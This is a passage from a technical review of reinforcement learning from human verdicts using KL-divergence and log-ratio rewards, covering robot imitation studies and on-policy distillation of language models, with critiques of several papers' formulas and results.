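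This holds only if the expert and the policy both choose actions based on the current state alone. Matching actions would not help with the red and blue cups, because the random robot and the approved attempts both choose red half the time at each place. *Chronos* (2026) describes the general case, where two histories lead to the same observation but call for different actions, and gives the policy its full history. *WorldToken* (2026) shows the same problem in evaluation, using a test where a robot reorders three coloured blocks. The standard checks accept any order of swaps, so *WorldToken* adds a stricter measure that requires the demonstrated order.

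More history makes the ratio harder to estimate. Ke and colleagues argue that imitation should ideally match the distribution of whole trajectories. They prove that the divergence between state-action distributions is never larger than the divergence between trajectory distributions, so the first can be small even when the second is large. But the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. In the washing example, two locations and 100 steps give about $10^{30}$ trajectories. One extra variable for whether the cup has been washed would be enough, but someone has to know in advance to add it.

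### Nothing better than the approved behaviour is wanted

When the KL divergence reaches zero, the policy's return matches the expert's but does not exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration* (Rengarajan, Vaidya et al., 2022) makes this point about most imitation algorithms, which do not use any reward from the task itself.

The log-ratio reward can discourage an improvement. Suppose each attempt lasts 200 steps, and in every approved attempt the robot took 150 steps to carry the cup to the shelf, leaving 50 steps with the cup in place. The robot then finds a route that takes 50 steps. If the approved set stays the same, each step with the cup at the shelf now earns log(0.25/0.75), or −1.10, and each step of carrying earns +1.10. Training therefore pushes the robot back towards the slow route.

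Collecting fresh approvals helps if people approve fast attempts more often than slow ones. If they approve every attempt that ends with the cup on the shelf, speed doesn't affect which attempts are approved. Once every attempt succeeds, all rewards are zero, even if the robot is still slow. People would then need to rate faster attempts higher.

Rengarajan and colleagues propose a different remedy, an algorithm called LOGO, which combines a sparse task reward with guidance from a demonstrator. In each round, LOGO makes a small change to the policy to raise the task reward, then moves the policy closer to the demonstrator's choices of action. The size limit on the second move shrinks as training continues. The demonstrator therefore matters most at the start, when the policy almost never earns the task reward, and the policy can later do better than the demonstrator. In simulated robot tasks,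 LOGO performed almost as well as an algorithm with a dense reward. The proof that the guidance helps assumes that the demonstrator's actions are better than the policy's by some margin in every state, which is reasonable only early in training.

LOGO compares action choices, not state distributions, but the same idea would suit human verdicts. The verdict could serve as the sparse task reward, with the log-ratio reward as guidance whose weight gradually decreases. The credit assignment problem would return, but only once most attempts succeed and the verdicts are easier to learn from.

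The approved behaviour also has to be good. If the camera angle hid that the cup was standing half off the shelf in two of the 20 approved attempts, a policy that matches the approved set exactly will repeat the mistake in a tenth of its attempts, even without learning to exploit the error. The confidence weights described earlier can reduce the influence of such approvals only if the person doubted them.

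### The policy can reach the expert's distribution

A policy cannot choose any state distribution it likes. It has to start where the attempt starts and can only go where its actions take it. Burnwal and colleagues give the exact condition, a set of equations called the Bellman flow constraints, one for each state $s$:

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\,P(s_0 = s) + \gamma\sum_{x,b} \mu(x,b)\,P(s \mid x,b)$$

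Here $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, $P(s_0 = s)$ is the chance of starting there, and $P(s \mid x,b)$ is the chance of arriving there after taking action $b$ in state $x$. The time spent in a state must equal the time accounted for by starting there and by arriving from elsewhere. If the expert's distribution satisfies this condition for the policy's own body and environment, some policy matches it exactly. Otherwise the KL divergence never reaches zero, and the policy with the closest distribution may be one that nobody would choose.

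The reward can fail badly to track what people want when a slow robot learns from a fast one. In each approved attempt of 100 steps, the fast robot leaves the cup on the table for 20 steps, carries it for 20 and has it on the shelf for the last 60. The slow robot needs 90 steps to carry the cup, so it can finish in 100 steps only if it leaves the cup on the table for at most 10.

| Behaviour | On the table | Carrying | On the shelf | Reverse KL |
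|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast robot (expert) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Slow robot, succeeds every time | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.17 |
| Slow robot, succeeds in 60% of attempts and never touches the cup in the others | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.68 |

The slow robot could succeed every time, but the policy in the last row matches the expert better and is close to the best match the slow robot can achieve. The slow robot spends a far larger share of its time carrying than the expert does, so each carrying step earns a negative reward. It can easily carry less by leaving the cup on the table in some attempts.

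Longer attempts would solve this case. With 450 steps, the slow robot could match the expert's state distribution by leaving the cup on the table for 90 steps, carrying it for 90 and leaving it on the shelf for 270.

Such mismatches also arise between robots of the same model. Burnwal and colleagues list mechanical faults, low batteries, slippery floors and heavier loads as possible causes. Researchers then usually match only states, since the actions that worked for one robot may not work for the other. This makes the expert easier to match, but it discards the action data that would have shown whether the robot was pressing too hard on the shelf. The more the recorded state contains, the more ways the robot may be unable to match the expert's distribution.

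Using approvals of the robot's own attempts avoids most of this problem, because the robot has already reached every state in them. But an approved set that contains only lucky attempts, as in the example of the slipping cup, may still have a distribution that no policy can match.

An unreachable target isn't always harmful. Ghasemipour and colleagues drew target distributions by hand, as lines and points in space, without checking that any policy could match them. A simulated arm trained on one such target learned to push an object, though far less well than with an ordinary reward for the task. They also suggest comparing only a few features of the state, such as the position of a walking robot. When two robots have different bodies, it is often simplest to leave out the features that one of them can't reproduce.

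Huey and colleagues acknowledge that ORCA shares this weakness. If a video includes a stage the robot physically cannot reach, the policy fails because every later reward depends on matching that stage first.

### Every approved way of doing the task counts

Low KL divergence is sufficient for a good return under the assumptions above, but it is not necessary. In the earlier example of the tree, suppose people approve equally of going left and going right, and the two routes share no states. A robot that always goes left, exactly matching the approved attempts on that route, does what people asked for, yet each step earns log ½ and the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.693. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the return bound allows a loss of up to 118, while the actual loss is zero.

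Because the routes don't overlap, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D(d_\pi \,\|\, d_E) = D(\text{choice of route}) + \text{average } D \text{ within the chosen route}$$

For the robot that always goes left, the first part is log 2 and the second is zero, so the whole penalty comes from not going right often enough. If the robot starts to go right in 1% of its attempts, it receives a reward of log(0.5/0.01), or 3.91, for each step on the right and −0.68 for each step on the left. Training therefore pushes it to use both routes equally. The reverse KL's preference for a single mode made it attractive for learning from approvals, but that preference applies only when the policy cannot reproduce both modes.

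Often this does no harm, but it matters if the robot is better at one of the routes. Suppose it tries both equally often and succeeds in 99% of attempts on the left and 80% on the right. About 55% of the approved attempts then go left. A policy that chooses its route in these proportions succeeds in 90.5% of attempts, while one that always goes left succeeds in 99%. As with the two levers, fresh approvals would gradually correct this, but a fixed approved set would not.

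The constant penalty is also a problem if the robot can end an attempt early. The robot that always goes left behaves faultlessly but receives a total reward of −139 over 200 steps, so it has an incentive to stop as soon as possible.

The usual remedy is to condition on the mode. Each approved attempt gets a label for its route, the policy receives a label at the start of each attempt, and the ratio compares only states with the same label. The KL divergence is then zero for a robot that goes left when told to. If people don't mind which route the robot takes, they can give it the same label every time.

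Someone or something has to supply the labels. Ke and colleagues describe InfoGAIL, an extension of GAIL that is designed to discover the modes automatically and learn a policy for each. They warn that this becomes extremely slow when there are many modes, and argue that for many tasks learning one is enough.

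## What have experiments found?

Experiments since 2018 support the idea that one score per attempt can be enough to teach a simulated robot complicated movements if the learning system uses the best attempts to compute a reward for every step. There is much less evidence for the other parts of the method, human verdicts and the KL divergence. In most of the studies, a program picked the good attempts or could have, and the researchers usually compared the policy with those attempts using a measure other than the KL divergence.

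### One score per attempt

Simulated robots normally receive a reward at every step, for example for moving forward. Gangwani and colleagues withheld these rewards and gave the robot only their total at the end of each attempt, much as a person might score the whole attempt. The ten highest-scoring attempts so far served as the expert. At each step, the robot's policy received the Jensen-Shannon reward for behaviour that was more common in those ten attempts than in its own current behaviour. Training weighted this reward at 80% and the delayed total at 20%.

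The table compares this self-imitation with PPO. The scores are averages over five training runs of five million steps each.

| Robot | PPO, total only | Self-imitation, total only | PPO, reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 252 | 2,996 | 3,401 |
| Humanoid | 532 | 3,602 | 4,149 |
| Humanoid standing up | 44,000 | 181,000 | 100,000 |
| Hopper | 354 | 2,618 | 2,252 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 173 | 68 |
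| Inverted pendulum | 344 | 8,668 | 8,694 |

PPO learned very little when it received only the total reward. On the first two robots, self-imitation with the same information came within 15% of PPO with a reward at every step. It roughly matched that version of PPO on the pendulum and beat it on the other three.

Gangwani and colleagues also report that giving the matching reward all of the weight worked equally well. The scores were then used only to choose the ten best attempts, so that choice alone contained enough information to teach the task. This result is the most direct support for the central idea of the log-ratio reward.

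However, the program chose attempts more precisely than a person could. Even at 1,000 steps per attempt, five million steps is 5,000 attempts, and a person would have to notice when attempt 4,000 was slightly better than the tenth best so far. Approving or rejecting each attempt would be easier but would provide less information, and the study doesn't show whether the robots would still have learned from those judgments.

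Storing the ten best attempts also means storing mediocre ones when there is nothing better. In one maze, a region near the start gave 1 point per step, and a region behind a wall gave 10. Eight policies trained separately filled their stores with visits to the nearer region and got stuck there. When all eight trained together with a reward for behaving differently from one another, several reached the better region. A person might avoid the problem by rejecting every visit to the nearer region, but then the approved set would stay empty until an attempt got past the wall.

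*Match or Replay* tests simpler ways to reuse good attempts without changing the reward. For tasks with frequent rewards, the method stores only the best attempt so far and trains more often on the steps of new attempts that resemble it, as measured by optimal transport. For tasks with rare rewards, it stores ten successful attempts and sometimes trains on one of them as if the current policy had just produced it.

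The first version learned faster than PPO and an older self-imitation method on all ten simulated control tasks, with seven training runs each. Gangwani and colleagues' method was competitive on only two of the ten. However, all ten tasks gave a reward at every step, and that method's largest gains came when the reward arrived only at the end. The second version beat the same methods by a wide margin in mazes with a rare reward. It also beat PPO in 3D arenas that the policy saw only from a first-person view, where the goal might be behind a wall or inside a blocked tunnel.

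Too much imitation made the results worse, and the best share was between 10% and 30% on most tasks. The success of plain replay also shows that a policy can benefit from good attempts without an estimate of the density ratio. An experiment on the log-ratio reward should therefore include replay as a baseline, to test whether any gains come only from seeing the good attempts more often.

### Preferences instead of scores

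Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with preferences. Their algorithm, LOPE, keeps the eight most preferred attempts so far and compares each new attempt with all of them. Like LOGO, it first improves the policy on the task's own sparse reward in each round and then moves it towards the preferred attempts. LOPE measures how far the policy is from those attempts with a kernel distance (MMD). Both steps limit how far the policy can change.

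LOPE's reward for a step is the average distance from the preferred set, taken over all attempts that pass through that step's state and action. It trains the policy to minimize this number. (The printed definition averages over the preferred attempts instead, which would leave most steps without a reward.) On a grid, many attempts cross the same square, so different steps of an attempt get different rewards. On a robot, states almost never repeat, so each step belongs to only one attempt and all steps of that attempt get the same reward.

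In the cup example, attempt 37 would receive one number for all 200 steps, including the good grasp. LOPE can still rate attempt 37 as closer to the preferred attempts than an attempt in which the gripper stayed empty. That is more informative than two identical rejections, but it does not solve credit assignment within an attempt. The kernel reward described earlier does better here because it depends on the state.

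Wang and colleagues tested LOPE on four tasks, with ten training runs for each:

- In a grid of 26 by 36 squares, the policy had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure, which gave the only reward.
- Two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a hopper, had to run or hop forward, and received a reward only beyond a certain distance.
- A four-legged robot had to learn to walk and then find its way through a maze.

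LOPE learned faster than all the baselines. These included PPO, two exploration methods, two self-imitation methods and PEBBLE, which trains a reward model on comparisons between short clips. In the four-legged robot's maze, PEBBLE never received a positive reward. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, LOPE's final performance was close to that of a version of PPO given a detailed reward at every step. Wang and colleagues present these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

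The preferences were unusually helpful because they indicated which route the policy should take. Wang and colleagues refer to a human annotator, but a program could apply the rules they describe. In the grid, an attempt counted as better if it picked up the key, opened the door or entered the treasure room, and among similar attempts the shorter one was better. The other tasks had three waypoints each, with extra credit for speed and low effort. The study doesn't include a natural baseline, which is PPO with a small bonus at each waypoint.

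The two self-imitation methods had fewer attempts to learn from because they depended on ones that had scored well on the task's own reward, while LOPE could already learn from an attempt that had picked up the key. The comparison supports using preferences in hard-to-explore tasks, but it doesn't show that the kernel distance is better than a classifier.

In two further tests in the grid, the researchers removed one part of LOPE at a time. Without the preference step, the policy never found the treasure. Without the step that improves the task reward, it found the treasure but learned slowly. The researchers also mislabelled 10%, 20% or 30% of the preferred attempts, and LOPE did best when none were mislabelled.

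LOPE has a proven lower bound on how much each round improves the policy, but the bound is weak. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state between the policy's action distribution and that of the preferred attempts. LOPE uses the kernel distance and does not minimise this divergence. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the divergence by about 20,000 and the gain by 100, so it is positive only if the policy already acts almost exactly like the preferred attempts.

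### Moving away from poor attempts

Ratings also identify behaviour to avoid. In their work on multi-level reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues start with a reward model trained on ratings of short segments. They then fit a Gaussian to the states and actions in each rating class except the highest, and use the KL divergence to push the policy away from these classes. The worst class has a weight of 1, the next 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. The KL divergence affects the policy's training directly instead of providing a per-step reward.

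The only baseline was the same method without the KL terms. The table shows both versions' average scores over ten runs on six simulated control tasks.

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 342 → 395 | 403 → 418 | 350 → 429 | 307 → 382 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 706 → 856 | 789 → 861 | 698 → 791 | 829 → 874 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 531 → 519 | 512 → 579 | 558 → 635 | 560 → 646 |
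| Half-cheetah | 163 → 261 | 239 → 337 | 205 → 297 | 235 → 304 |
| Walker | 633 → 724 | 606 → 742 | 723 → 754 | 798 → 825 |
| Quadruped | 454 → 420 | 308 → 477 | 228 → 742 | 200 → 307 |

The KL terms raised the score in 22 of the 24 comparisons, which is very unlikely by chance. Most of the gains are small relative to the variation between runs, and only four exceed twice their standard error. One of these four, the quadruped's jump from 228 to 742, is probably a copying mistake, because the higher score and its standard error (742.05 ± 50.99) are identical to those for the walker with four classes.

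It isn't clear who gave the ratings. In the pseudocode, humans rate the attempts, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part or how many ratings they gave. The table covers 480 training runs, so rating new attempts in every run would have been a lot of work. Wu and colleagues didn't train on the tasks' built-in rewards, which they used only to score the finished policies.

The printed formulas also do not do what the text describes. The aim is to increase the KL divergence between the policy and the low-rated attempts. But the update moves the policy in the direction of

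$$\nabla(\text{expected reward}) - \nabla \sum_i \omega_i\, D(D_i \,\|\, D_\pi)$$

where $D_i$ is the distribution of class $i$ and $\omega_i$ its weight. Because of the minus sign, this update makes the divergence smaller. Combined with the correct formula for the KL divergence, it would pull the policy towards the low-rated attempts, and most strongly towards the worst.

The printed formula for the divergence has an error of its own. For a single measurement with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, it becomes (apart from a constant)

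$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_\pi^2} - \frac{(\mu_i-\mu_\pi)^2}{\sigma_\pi^2} + \log\frac{\sigma_\pi^2}{\sigma_i^2}\right]$$

The middle term should have a plus sign. The two errors cancel for the means, so the policy's average behaviour would move away from the failures as intended, but they do not cancel for the variance. Once the means are more than $\sigma_i$ apart, the update keeps shrinking the policy's variance towards zero, which would make its behaviour increasingly uniform.

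The scores suggest that the code did not pull the policy towards failures, but the formulas don't show what it did instead. The results are therefore evidence that an extra term computed from the ratings can help, but only weak evidence that it helps by moving the policy away from poor attempts. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested how to set the weights.

Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, use only failures. A random policy produced the attempts, and users with a basic understanding of the tasks evaluated them. A classifier then learns to tell the current policy's behaviour from the failures, and part of the reward at each step is the logarithm of its output. If $d_F$ is the distribution of the failures, the best possible classifier gives

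$$\log D(s,a) = \log\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)+d_F(s,a)}$$

The reward is −0.69 for states that are equally common in the policy's runs and in the failures, and −0.01 for states that are 99 times as common in the policy's runs. It can therefore train a robot to stop flailing at random, but it hardly changes after that. Further guidance has to come from the task's own reward and a term that favours actions with better-than-average results.

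Across six simulated tasks with ten runs each, the version that used PPO beat plain PPO on four. The largest gain was on the humanoid, where it scored 5,595 against 559 for plain PPO. It did worse than plain PPO on the half-cheetah, scoring 1,350 against 1,697. On most tasks it also beat GAIL and another method that learns from expert demonstrations. That comparison is hard to interpret because GAIL may not have been working properly. It scored only 67 on the half-cheetah, and a method with access to an expert should not do so much worse than plain PPO.

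### Naming the stage an attempt reached

Newer methods use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to judge how far a robot got. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into ordered phases, such as approaching a needle, grasping it and lifting it. GPT-5.4 processes images from a whole attempt and identifies the furthest phase the robot reached and when it first got there. The policy receives extra reward within ten steps of that moment. It is also trained to copy the recorded actions, especially those near that moment.

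The table shows average success on five simulated surgical tasks, with eight training runs for each. All of the feedback came from programs.

| Feedback | Success |
|---|---|
| Task success only | 12.3% |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 27.9% |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 35.0% |
| Similarity between one picture and a description of the task | 44.0% |
| The same similarity score, using several views | 52.1% |
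| Phase and first arrival | 75.2% |
| True phases from the simulator | 88.6% |

The large gap between phase feedback and ratings is partly due to differences in how the policies learned from them. In a separate experiment with longer training, GPT-5.4 either named the phase and its timing or gave the attempt a single number, with the same pictures, recorded attempts and learning procedure. Success was 84.2% with phases and 76.8% with single numbers, a gap of 7.4 points instead of 47. Most of this gap came from one task, inserting a shunt, where the difference was 20 points. On the other four tasks, it was between 3 and 6 points.

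The results also depend on where the recorded attempts came from. The main experiment used 960 attempts by policies that had trained with a detailed reward that used information from inside the simulator. In another comparison, average success was 84.8% with attempts of this kind, 73.3% with attempts by policies that had trained only on task success, and 33.7% with random attempts. Phase feedback makes good use of partial successes, but the recorded attempts have to include them.

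A policy can learn a lot from such partial successes. In a peg-moving task, only 21.7% of the recorded attempts succeeded, but the trained policy succeeded 73.4% of the time. The timing of the reward also mattered. A real robot that picked up blocks succeeded in 18 of 20 trials when the moment of arrival was rewarded, but in only 6 when the same credit was spread over the whole attempt. This may be a problem for methods such as LOPE, which gives every step of an attempt the same reward when used on a robot.

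The dense reward was not enough by itself, however. In the needle-picking task, the full method reached 86.8%, but a version that used the reward without first copying the recorded actions reached only 12.6%. The log-ratio reward is normally used without this copying stage, so it could have the same problem on tasks that require precise movements.

In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to predict progress at every step. They generate failures in a simulator by making the gripper miss, collide with something or drop the object. Most of the labels follow simple rules. For example, if the robot lifts an object and then drops it, the reward rises until the drop and then falls. No person has to mark the steps. The training and test data together contain 27,000 attempts.

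On test data, the model's predictions differed from the labels by 0.081 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best competing model had an error of 0.230. Part of this advantage may come from the model having learned the same rules that produced the test labels. Its error rose to 0.259 on recordings of real robots, though the competing models also did worse there.

Gains in behaviour were smaller than gains in reward accuracy. Fang and colleagues added the predictions to the usual success reward while training a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. They scaled the predictions so that their total over an attempt was comparable to the reward for success. They ran 500 trials at each stage of training and described the results as "competitive or improved" compared with the success reward alone.

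The log-ratio reward would need less preparation than either of these methods because it finds useful stages by comparing attempts, without a list of phases or rules for how much progress each step represents. But it can reward a coincidence as if it were progress, whereas a person who writes a list of phases can leave coincidences out. None of these experiments compares the log-ratio reward with phase feedback or a trained progress model, so it isn't clear whether the extra preparation or the rewarded coincidences are the bigger problem in practice.

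### People, KL and independent checks

Most of the experiments had no human judges, but Tsao and colleagues' robot arm learned from a person's success labels. Wu and Cao also used human evaluations, but only of attempts by a random policy, where failure is easy to recognise. They warn that people disagree about what counts as a failure and that tiredness and lack of expertise affect the labels. The mislabelling test for LOPE is a poor substitute for such mistakes because random errors tend to average out, while a person with a bad view of the shelf may make the same mistake every time.

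The number of judgements a person would have to make is another obstacle. In the four-legged robot's maze, LOPE collects 30 attempts per round and compares each with eight stored ones, for a total of 240 comparisons. Wang and colleagues reduce the number as training goes on, but a person would still have to make hundreds of judgements early on. A vision-language model could take over some of this work. Liuchen and colleagues had a person label 45 videos of a real robot. GPT-5.4's labels matched the person's on whether the attempt succeeded in 41 of the videos, and on the exact phase in 71%.

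The experiments also do not show whether KL is a good choice of distance. Wang and colleagues argue that it becomes meaningless when the policy and the preferred attempts do not overlap, but they did not run LOPE with KL to see whether this causes problems in practice. The self-imitation studies used other distances. Chirra and colleagues compared several rewards, including the log ratio, under equal conditions, but they used expert demonstrations instead of verdicts. A fair test would keep the approved attempts and the learning algorithm the same and change only the reward. This control matters because, in the surgical experiments, most of the apparent advantage of phases over ratings disappeared once the learning procedure was the same.

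Most of the studies judge a finished policy by the task's own reward or success rate. This check is useful when the training signal came from somewhere else, as with the ratings of Wu and colleagues. It is less independent for Gangwani and colleagues, who had already used the same scores to choose which attempts to imitate. A robot could also score well for moving forward while moving in a way that people would reject. Researchers could test for this by showing the finished policies' attempts to people who gave no verdicts during training and checking whether approval rose along with the reward.

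## How does the method look for language models?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People usually judge only the finished response, so a single judgment may have to cover thousands of tokens.

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added, so the state and action fully determine it. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives an example in which the text is "The color of the sky" and the model generates "is", making the next state "The color of the sky is". The attempt ends when the model generates an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

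The language model setting removes two of the robot's difficulties. The state contains everything written so far, so it preserves the order of events. Physics also doesn't stop the policy from reaching the expert's distribution, as long as its network can represent the right probabilities. But states almost never repeat, since two responses share a state only while they agree on every token. Counting visits to each state therefore won't work, so the method uses the probabilities that language models compute for each token.

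### One divergence, many token rewards

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before $y_t$. By the chain rule of probability, the policy writes the response with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and the same holds for an expert model $\pi_E$. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the reverse KL between the two distributions of whole responses is

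$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big]$$

If we hold the earlier text fixed and average each term over the possible choices of $y_t$, the term becomes a KL divergence between two next-token distributions:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_E(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

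The divergence between whole responses is therefore the expected sum of the per-token divergences over text the policy generates. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this sum as its training objective. The reward for each token is $\log \pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, as in this three-token response.

| Token | Expert's probability | Policy's probability | Reward | Running total |
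|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.39 | −0.29 |

The expert writes this response with probability 0.09 and the policy with probability 0.12, so the total reward is log(0.09/0.12) = log 0.75. The total shows only that the policy writes the response slightly too often, while the per-token rewards show that the third token is the cause.

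The running total is the reward the robot would have received for each state, because a state's probability is the product of the token probabilities that lead to it. If the policy received this total at every step, the first token's log ratio would count three times and the third token's once. Rewarding each token separately counts each log ratio once.

The exact gradient credits each token with its own reward plus all later ones. For this response, that gives −0.29, −0.29 and −1.39. Many systems drop the later rewards and use 0, +1.10 and −1.39. This makes the signal less noisy but ignores any low rewards that a token causes later in the response.

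### An expert made from approved responses

When people have judged only whole responses, the expert model can be a copy of the language model, trained by supervised fine-tuning on the approved responses until it gives their tokens high probability. Sun and van der Schaar show that this training minimises the forward KL divergence between the distribution of the example responses and the model's distribution. The copy then supplies $\pi_E$ for every token the policy generates.

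If the approved responses came from the current policy and the copy fitted them perfectly, Bayes' rule would give

$$\frac{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{P(\text{approved} \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(\text{approved} \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The reward for a token is then the logarithm of the factor by which the token changes the chance of approval. Suppose people approve 8% of the policy's answers to a prompt. In the three-token example, the chance of approval is still 8% after the first token, rises to 24% after the second and falls to 6% after the third.

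A real copy will be less accurate, because most of the partial texts that the policy writes appear in no approved response and the copy has to generalise to them. Sun and van der Schaar treat the expert's probabilities as unknown and describe a classifier that separates example responses from the policy's own. Unlike the copy, the classifier is trained on the policy's mistakes, but it gives one number per response, so it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. They also warn that such adversarial training is unstable and takes a lot of compute.

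Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, get a reward for every token from the fine-tuned model alone. They start from the identity

$$\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model, $r$ is a reward that would explain the example responses, and $V(s)$ is the value still to come from state $s$. When we add this up over a response, all the values cancel except $V$ at the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. The log-probabilities therefore rank complete responses in the same order as $r$ does. Changing a reward in this way is called potential-based shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged.

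The identity holds for any language model, good or bad, if we set $V$ to zero and let $r$ be the log-probability. It therefore doesn't show that $r$ is what people want, and the reward can only be as good as the fine-tuned model.

Used directly, log-probabilities also have an end-of-text problem. Because they are never positive, they encourage the policy to stop early, as a mostly negative reward can in a robot's task. If each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of ten tokens scores −6.9 and one of 100 tokens scores −69. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

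$$\hat r = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

A token earns a positive reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In one example, changing the overtime rate in a correct pay calculation from 1.2 to 2.2 lowered the reward at the wrong digit and had little effect on the reward for most other tokens.

The reward was tested on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each first fine-tuned on 100,000 example responses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each model's answers after training with the reward to those of the fine-tuned version. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with ties counted as half a win.

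| Model | Reward at every token | Same reward, given only at the end | No checkpoint subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

Subtracting the checkpoint clearly matters. A dense reward helps Mistral a lot but adds only one to three points for the other models.

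However, the method does not minimise the KL divergence from the expert. Training starts from the fine-tuned model, which is also the expert, so the log-ratio reward would be zero for every token. Li and colleagues' reward is not zero because it compares the expert with a fixed checkpoint instead of the current policy. Like any frozen reward, it includes a bonus for moving away from an old policy, here the checkpoint. The improvement probably comes from pushing the policy further in the direction fine-tuning had already taken it.

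The study also involved no human verdicts. Language models wrote the example responses, and another language model judged the results.

### A stronger model as the expert

The per-token reward is more common in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". In the older form, the student copies text that the teacher wrote, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities supply the reward for each token.

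Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested this with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students 4 to 38 times smaller. Averaged over the student sizes, their method improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. The best divergence depended on the task. Moving from forward to reverse KL made the summaries less varied but often better.

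In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* argued for the method on the grounds that it saves compute. The teacher only scores the student's text, which takes much less compute than writing its own, and the student can learn from unfinished responses. The post cites these results for Qwen3, a family of open models, on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

| Training after fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
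|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own experiment, the lab raised a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same test from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. Extrapolating from smaller runs, it estimated that further fine-tuning would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computing to reach 70%. Fu, Huang and colleagues report that the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have also adopted this method or close variants.

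Thinking Machines Lab gives an example of which tokens the reward penalizes. A student model was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and it treated the question as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

The lab gives each token only its own reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. It concedes that including the rewards of later tokens is more correct mathematically, but found no benefit in practice. Li and colleagues' reward worked best when later tokens counted in full, but they only tried discount factors from 0.93 to 1, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

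### Text that never ends

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" in the sense that a low KL always means the student's behaviour has a high probability under the teacher. In 2026 experiments, training still produced undesirable text. In *Demystifying OPD*, Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026) observed responses suddenly growing longer and more repetitive until most hit the length limit, and then accuracy fell sharply. *SimpleOPD* (2026) reports similar growth in two other models, one of which still improved modestly at its task.

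One cause is that a teacher's next-token probabilities depend on the text it is given. In a test described in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), a teacher took over from a student 200 tokens after the student had started to repeat itself, and it continued the loop in 93% of cases. The teacher's probabilities would therefore penalise each further repetition only slightly, even if the teacher would rarely start such a loop itself.

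Averaging the reward over the response makes this worse. Suppose the teacher is a thousand times less likely than the student to start a loop. The student gets a reward of −6.9 for starting it and zero for each repeated token after that, so the average over 2,000 tokens is −0.003. A normal 200-token answer with a reward of −0.02 per token has a better total, −4, but a worse average. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies this problem and its opposite, in which the student makes a promising start and then stops before giving an answer.

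A mismatch in formatting can have a similar effect. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that if the teacher and student use different end-of-text tokens, the reward can teach the student not to end its answers. Making the software recognise both tokens was not enough, so the researchers had to align the probabilities of ending.

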